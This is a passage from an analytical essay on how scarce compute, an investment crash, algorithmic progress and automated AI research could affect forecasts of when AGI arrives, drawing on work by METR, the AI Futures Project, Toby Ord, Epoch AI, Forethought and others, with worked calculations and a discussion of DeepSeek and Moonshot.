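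The model also fits the years since 2024 poorly. The time horizon began to double about every four months that year, which by the figures above would require compute to grow more than 10x a year. Frontier training compute has grown only about 5x a year, so something else must have helped, such as new training methods or more compute for each task.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a leader of the AI Futures Project, suggested one possible cause in December 2025. Companies had greatly increased reinforcement learning from a small share of training compute, but they couldn't keep increasing it so fast once it made up most of the total. He therefore expected the horizon's growth to fall back towards its older rate around that time. Nearly a year later, METR's measurements still showed no slowdown.

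The forecast's spending plan is out of date too. OpenAI later committed to much more computing capacity, but it has missed a revenue target and raised less money than it wanted. For a year or two, its compute could grow faster than Whitfill and colleagues assumed, then slow more sharply. Their dates are therefore less useful than their method, which can be applied to any projection of compute growth.

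### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) accounts for both slower growth in compute and AI's help in research. It forecasts when AI could replace a leading company's entire coding staff, a milestone called an automated coder. Slower projected growth in compute and the human workforce put this milestone about a year later than in the group's previous model, and counting experimental compute as a limit on research added another year.

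The assumed shape of the time-horizon trend made a larger difference. Kokotajlo's version of the model gave 2029 for the automated coder if each doubling took less time than the last, but 2034 if every doubling took the same time. The date was 2030 if every doubling took four months. The group expects doublings to get faster because an AI that could beat people at tasks of any length would have no finite time horizon. That is a reasonable point about the final stage, but it doesn't show when doublings will start to speed up.

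The group now relies less on time horizons, partly because nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives more weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x, that the gain above 1x doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to about 20x:

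5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

If slower compute halved the growth of uplift, the wait would be about 42 months. So the delay still depends on how far away the goal is, even when progress is measured by uplift instead of time horizons.

These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't show what would happen if investors withdrew. Their compute projections date from December 2025. The AI Futures Project's views also change quickly. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. This three-month revision was about as large as the effect of slower growth in compute and labour in the group's model.

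### Toby Ord's case for slower progress from 2027

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, thinks developers will soon get less from each increase in compute. He predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* (February 2026). His main reason is that recent progress came partly from scaling up reinforcement learning and the time models spend thinking, both of which started small.

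If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. Once it takes half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. Ord thought developers could increase the compute they spend on reinforcement learning roughly tenfold before it matched what they spend on learning from text, and perhaps another tenfold by using larger budgets for both.

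Reinforcement learning is also inefficient. A model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and then learn only whether its final answer was right. Ord estimates that this may teach it only a millionth as much per unit of compute as learning to predict text, according to Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*

Longer thinking uses more compute every time someone uses the model. Wiblin says that more than two thirds of the improvement in reasoning models seems to have come from giving them more time to think. Going from almost no thinking to a minute was feasible, but there aren't enough chips to give every ordinary question 10 or 100 minutes. Slower chip production would make this shortage worse.

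Ord told 80,000 Hours that halving a model's remaining error takes about a million times as much compute. At that rate, a tenfold increase in compute reduces error by only 11%. But if the relationship that Whitfill and colleagues found held over such a large range, a millionfold increase would make the time horizon about 530 times longer. Small reductions in error can accompany large gains in useful work, so the error figures alone don't show that scaling is a poor investment.

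*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* argues that progress would remain fast even if AI spending stopped growing as a share of the economy. Better algorithms multiply effective compute by about 3 each year and better hardware by 1.4, so it would still grow tenfold every 1.6 years. This assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate with far fewer new chips for experiments. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, if compute grew only 1.4x a year, algorithmic progress would also slow to about 1.4x a year, and a tenfold increase in effective compute would take about 3.5 years.

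Wiblin calls Ord's analysis the best public one he knows of, but he and Todd both note that companies have kept finding new ways to improve their models. Even people inside the companies can only guess whether this will continue.

Ord's prediction is mainly about 2027 and later, so it is too early to judge. The steady growth in time horizons during 2026 is only weak evidence against it, because he expected extra spending on each task to keep them rising. He also expects reinforcement learning to help most where a computer can check the answer. METR's new results seem to fit this, since Faisal reports that models still do worse than people on work that requires judgement.

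### Would investors push labs towards products?

A crash could slow research even if the number of chips kept growing. *Finance and AI Timelines*, an essay written soon after the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario came out in April 2025, argues that investors value AI companies mainly for their ordinary products. At the time, OpenAI was worth $260 billion, Anthropic $61.5 billion and Safe Superintelligence $32 billion. The essay suggests that investors gave the three companies similar chances of building AGI but thought OpenAI was much more likely to become the next Google or Facebook.

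In a bear market, those investors would want profits sooner. Companies would move staff and money from AGI research to products such as customer-service agents, which need different skills from an AI researcher. The essay predicted that this would happen within 12 to 18 months. It hasn't happened on anything like that scale, but investors kept providing money for most of that time, so the theory has barely been tested.

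Respondents to the essay questioned how much power investors have, noting that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already prevailed over a board that tried to remove him. One respondent also doubted that OpenAI could raise its revenue much with methods it wasn't already using, and argued that the main way to improve profits would therefore be to cut research. Another pointed out that Google was at or near the front of the field and could pay for research from its profits.

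The essay's distinction between research and products also looks weaker now. Good coding agents help AI researchers and can be sold to businesses. Anthropic now has higher revenue than OpenAI, though its consumer business is smaller.

The model by Whitfill and colleagues gives a rough idea of the cost if labs did make this change. Suppose a lab halves the share of compute it gives to experiments, while its total compute and training runs keep growing as before. The lasting loss is:

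0.454 × 0.95 ≈ 0.43 doublings of the time horizon

At seven months per doubling, that is a delay of about three months. A single shift towards products therefore matters much less than years of slower growth in compute. The delay would be longer if the best researchers left, or if the lab stopped working on an idea that nobody else was pursuing.

### What a crash would be evidence of

A crash slows progress toward AGI by reducing the money for chips and experiments. It may also be a sign that AI was less capable or less useful than people thought, in which case AGI was further away than forecast even before the crash.

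Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that current methods would lead to AGI by the end of 2031 if funding continued. They think a crash has a 30% chance of happening if those methods are good enough and a 50% chance if they aren't. After a crash, their estimate becomes:

(0.4 × 0.3) ÷ (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 29%

They then have to lower it again to allow for the lost investment. If higher interest rates caused the crash and were equally likely in both cases, the first step would leave the estimate at 40%, and only the lost investment would lower it.

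The events of autumn 2026 had several causes. Interest rates, votes against data centres and a scandal at Nvidia provide little evidence about how close AGI is. Weak sales of GPT-6.2 are more relevant, but customers may have preferred a rival's model. Anthropic's sales were strong at the same time, and METR found that AI models' time horizons were still growing quickly.

Revenue is probably better evidence than share prices. In December 2025 Kokotajlo said he would expect AGI sooner if AI revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026, and later if it only doubled or grew more slowly. The AI Futures Project then put frontier AI company revenue at about $20 billion a year. Anthropic's run rate alone was more than three times that by the end of July, though OpenAI's growth has since stalled.

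Investors may also have expected AI companies to become ordinary technology companies rather than to build AGI. If *Finance and AI Timelines* is right about this, a fall in share prices mostly reflects lower hopes for subscriptions, advertising and cloud services, and is weaker evidence about whether AI can eventually do nearly all cognitive work. Anyone who discounts the crash for this reason should also discount the earlier high share prices as evidence that AGI was near.

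Forecasters could also mistake slower progress after a crash for a sign that the methods are failing. If companies train smaller models and run fewer experiments, the time horizon will grow more slowly even if the methods work as well as before. To tell whether the methods are failing, forecasters would have to compare progress with the compute that companies used, as Whitfill and colleagues do, instead of with the time that has passed.

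## Can better algorithms or automated research make up for scarce compute?

A lab that can't get more chips can try to get more out of the ones it has by using better algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then after five years a fixed stock of chips could do as much as 243 times as many chips running today's algorithms, which would make up for a severe shortage. But nobody knows the rate of improvement precisely, and some of the improvement may depend on using more compute.

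### How fast algorithms improve

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho compared the main estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency in training is growing. The highest is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI.)

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Plausible range | Method |
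|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x | Statistical model |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3x | 2x to 40x | Statistical model |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6x | 2x to 50x | Statistical model |
| MIRI, 2025 | 20x | 2x to 200x | Lines through the most efficient models |

The statistical models predict a system's performance from its compute and release date, and count any improvement that compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress. Ho's 2024 model assumed that all labs had equally good algorithms at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the estimated algorithmic progress up to nine times slower.

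MIRI looked at which models reached each level of capability with the least compute, and fitted trend lines to them to estimate how fast the compute needed falls. Few models qualify, so a single pair can give an absurd result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would grow by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

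The estimates also cover different things. Ho's 2024 figure covers learning from text in models from 2012 to 2023, while MIRI studied models from 2023 to 2025 and included later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. Even estimates that agree may not support each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that one well-known figure of about 3x a year is for the cost of running models, not training them.

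Distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one, makes progress look even faster. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but it doesn't by itself produce a model better than the best one available.

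Ho's own guess is that algorithms improve 10x a year, with a range of 2x to 50x. If they improved 10x a year regardless of compute growth, and compute growth fell from 4x to 1.5x a year, effective compute would grow 15x a year instead of 40x. On a log scale, progress would slow by 27% (log 15 ÷ log 40 ≈ 0.73), compared with 39% if algorithms improved 3x a year.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

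In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency that Ho's 2024 study estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with and without various improvements. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7x, but the improvements together gave only 7.9x. Even allowing for changes they didn't test, the total for small models was under 100x.

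Researchers compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network, and found that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to the typical large training run of 2023, they estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360x from all the changes they considered. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale, and both improve efficiency more in larger runs.

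Measured algorithmic progress can continue even when nobody is inventing anything. If a developer uses the same transformer design every year but increases training compute 4.1x each time, the transformer's efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but only while compute keeps growing.

The improvements that worked equally well at every scale came to only 2.6x over those eleven years, or about 1.09x a year. Adding rough allowances for better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raises this to about 1.26x a year. If only these gains continued after compute stopped growing, algorithms would make up for very little of the shortage.

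A new invention can bring a large gain without any growth in compute. At the scale of 2017, the transformer was about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM, a gain equal to roughly three years of compute growth at 4x a year. Researchers short of compute could still find something as good, but it would be harder for them to recognise if its advantage were small in tests that use little compute.

The study's experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so its estimate for 2023 extrapolates across more than four orders of magnitude of compute. It also doesn't cover reasoning models or other changes since 2023. Ho notes that AI improved in the year before his February 2026 article without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this improvement more easily than scale does.

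In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han separated the effects of better datasets from those of better model designs between 2019 and 2025. On a reading they call naive, most of the progress up to 2024 came from data. Preparing better data takes skilled work but relatively few chips, so this progress could continue during a chip shortage. Some of the improvements, such as filtering out bad web pages, can probably be made only once.

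*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests another explanation for Gundlach's results. Researchers may have looked for algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for improvements that work at a fixed scale.

### Can more researchers replace missing compute?

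Research needs both people (or AI systems) to think of ideas and compute to test them. Economists often describe such combinations with a CES production function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution":

Speed of research = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C is research compute and L is research labour, with both set to 1 today. The elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps the speed of research, however much labour is added.

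The table shows what happens when labour increases and compute stays the same.

| Substitution | Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.71 | 2.4x speed | 4.9x | 5.7x |
| Intermediate | 1 | 3.2x | 32x | No ceiling |
| Easy | 2.58 | 4.6x | 330x | No ceiling |

How easily labour can substitute for compute makes only about a twofold difference with ten times the labour, but nearly a seventyfold difference with a thousand times as much, which AI might provide.

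Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. A company that can easily substitute compute for researchers should respond by buying much more compute per employee. The four companies did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58.

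Another version of the analysis assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs. Models grew so fast that these experiments became more expensive even as each unit of compute became cheaper. Their cost rose faster than wages, but companies kept paying for them instead of relying on more staff. The estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless experiments increase too.

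The answer depends on whether researchers need more compute or more large experiments, and the data can't show which. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company per year. They also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This held the number of large experiments constant, which seriously weakens the second estimate. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs.

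### The case for a software intelligence explosion

In a software intelligence explosion, AI would improve its own algorithms faster and faster without new hardware. Each improvement would make the AIs doing the research smarter or more numerous, which would help them find the next one. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that this feedback could be strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

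In a 2025 paper for Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, Tom Davidson answered the objection that compute would run short (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*). The objection relies on estimates from other industries of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital. The estimate for American manufacturing is about 0.7, which would limit AI research to roughly six times its present speed. Davidson doubts that manufacturing is a good guide, because the estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, and they cover extra workers but not smarter or faster ones.

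He thinks a ceiling below ten times today's speed is implausible, because an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and make every part of the software more efficient. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a lab that doubles their efficiency can run twice as many experiments on the same chips.

A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and better algorithms don't increase their number. Davidson answers that the world can now run far fewer of these experiments than a decade ago, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. Gundlach and colleagues' findings weaken this answer. If much of the measured progress came automatically from larger training runs, it could have continued even while a shortage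 of large experiments was holding researchers back.

The ceiling also depends on how heavily compute is weighted relative to labour. The table weights them equally, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that staff accounted for about a third of the cost of developing models. Giving compute two thirds of the weight lowers the ceiling for hard substitution from 5.7x to 2.8x.

AI would also have to do almost every part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a limit for the case where some tasks still need people. If a is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks (with σ below 1), unlimited compute can increase research capacity at most by:

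1 ÷ (1 − a)^(1/(1 − σ))

With an elasticity of 0.5, the limit is 4x if AI can do half of the tasks and 100x if it can do 90%. Making AI cheaper to run therefore matters less than training it to do the tasks that still need people.

Training takes time as well. Ord shows that for AI progress to become infinitely fast in a finite time, the time each new generation takes would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. Less extreme acceleration is still possible. Davidson defines an explosion as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year without more hardware. If each generation took three months, each would have to be about 18 times as efficient as the last to reach that threshold.

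Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that using more AI agents on the same problem leads to more repetition and wasted work, and predicts that progress will look closer to linear than exponential. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a lack of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

Davidson gave a 10% to 40% chance of an intelligence explosion despite the limits on compute. Ho thinks it is less likely than he did before studying the role of scale, but he doesn't rule it out.

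### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how useful each new model would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more compute or human researchers. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In their model, 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% better, and 1% better algorithms add about 0.065 points to the index. To sustain the acceleration, each extra point would have to increase research effort by at least:

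1% ÷ 0.065 ≈ 15%

Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Engineers at Anthropic estimated in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. If AI had given them no benefit at the start, their productivity rose by about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The feedback was therefore too weak, though Cunningham and colleagues think it has been getting stronger.

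This conclusion depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. It assumes that algorithms had been improving, and research effort growing, by about 3x a year. If algorithms had improved 10x a year from the same effort, the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, and a fourfold gain over 16 points, or about 9% a point, would be enough. But the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4x to 2x. Even a 2x gain over 16 points is about 4% a point, which is below both thresholds.

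The labs' other figures show that they are using AI much more, but don't show how much research has sped up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, but has not reached full self-improvement. Its engineers merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, because some of it may be needlessly long or unimportant.

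In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This figure measures how much compute OpenAI uses for AI labour, not what that labour produces, and the share may have started out tiny. It also shows that automated researchers need chips to run, so when chips are scarce, a lab has to choose between running more AI researchers and giving them more experiments.

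Some outside evidence shows less impressive results from automated research. METR (2026) studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human labour cost very roughly $2,500 for each further 1% improvement. After spending more than $10,000 on preliminary runs with AI agents, METR estimated that the agents were better value than people only for budgets below a threshold somewhere between zero and $3,000.

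AI could speed up one part of research but not the others, which would then limit further progress. For example, if coding takes half of an engineer's time, even much faster coding would less than double the engineer's output.

### Does scarcity make labs more efficient?

Chinese labs have had to work with fewer and weaker chips because of American export controls. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. According to its technical report, each token passed through 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, and the training data came to 14.8 trillion tokens:

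6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about a sixth of the estimated compute used for GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier. That is a saving of about 2.8x a year. The real gain was larger because V3 was also the better model, but the comparison suggests that DeepSeek's progress was close to the usual rate.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. To compensate, its engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication. A company with unrestricted chips would have had less reason to do this work, so scarcity probably affected what DeepSeek's engineers chose to improve.

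DeepSeek put the cost of V3's training run at $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that final training runs make up about as small a share of research compute at Chinese companies as at OpenAI. If that share was 10% for V3, the total research compute cost about $56 million.

Moonshot, another Chinese lab, released Kimi K2 in July 2025. By the same calculation, its training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 4, released the same month, used roughly 170 times as much and did better on difficult reasoning tests. Moonshot trained K2 with a version of Muon, a method published by independent researchers. Moonshot had found that Muon could halve the compute needed for training. K2's design was also close to that of DeepSeek's V3, so Moonshot saved compute partly by building on other people's published work.

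Chinese labs may also have trained their models on the outputs of American ones. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this. DeepSeek later acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data included many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but said it hadn't collected them deliberately. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using fake accounts to obtain more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude, and Moonshot of obtaining more than 3.4 million.

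These are accusations by competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much the exchanges helped. At 2,000 tokens each, 3.4 million exchanges would come to about 7 billion tokens, or less than 0.05% of K2's training text. But a small number of good examples can help a lot in the later stages of training. Ho thinks DeepSeek's rapid progress towards matching o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, is less surprising if software improves severalfold a year, especially if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation.

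The Chinese labs show that a company with little compute can follow closely behind companies with much more. They are weaker evidence that better algorithms could make up for a worldwide shortage, because then no lab with more compute would be testing which ideas work at large scale or training a better model for the others to imitate.
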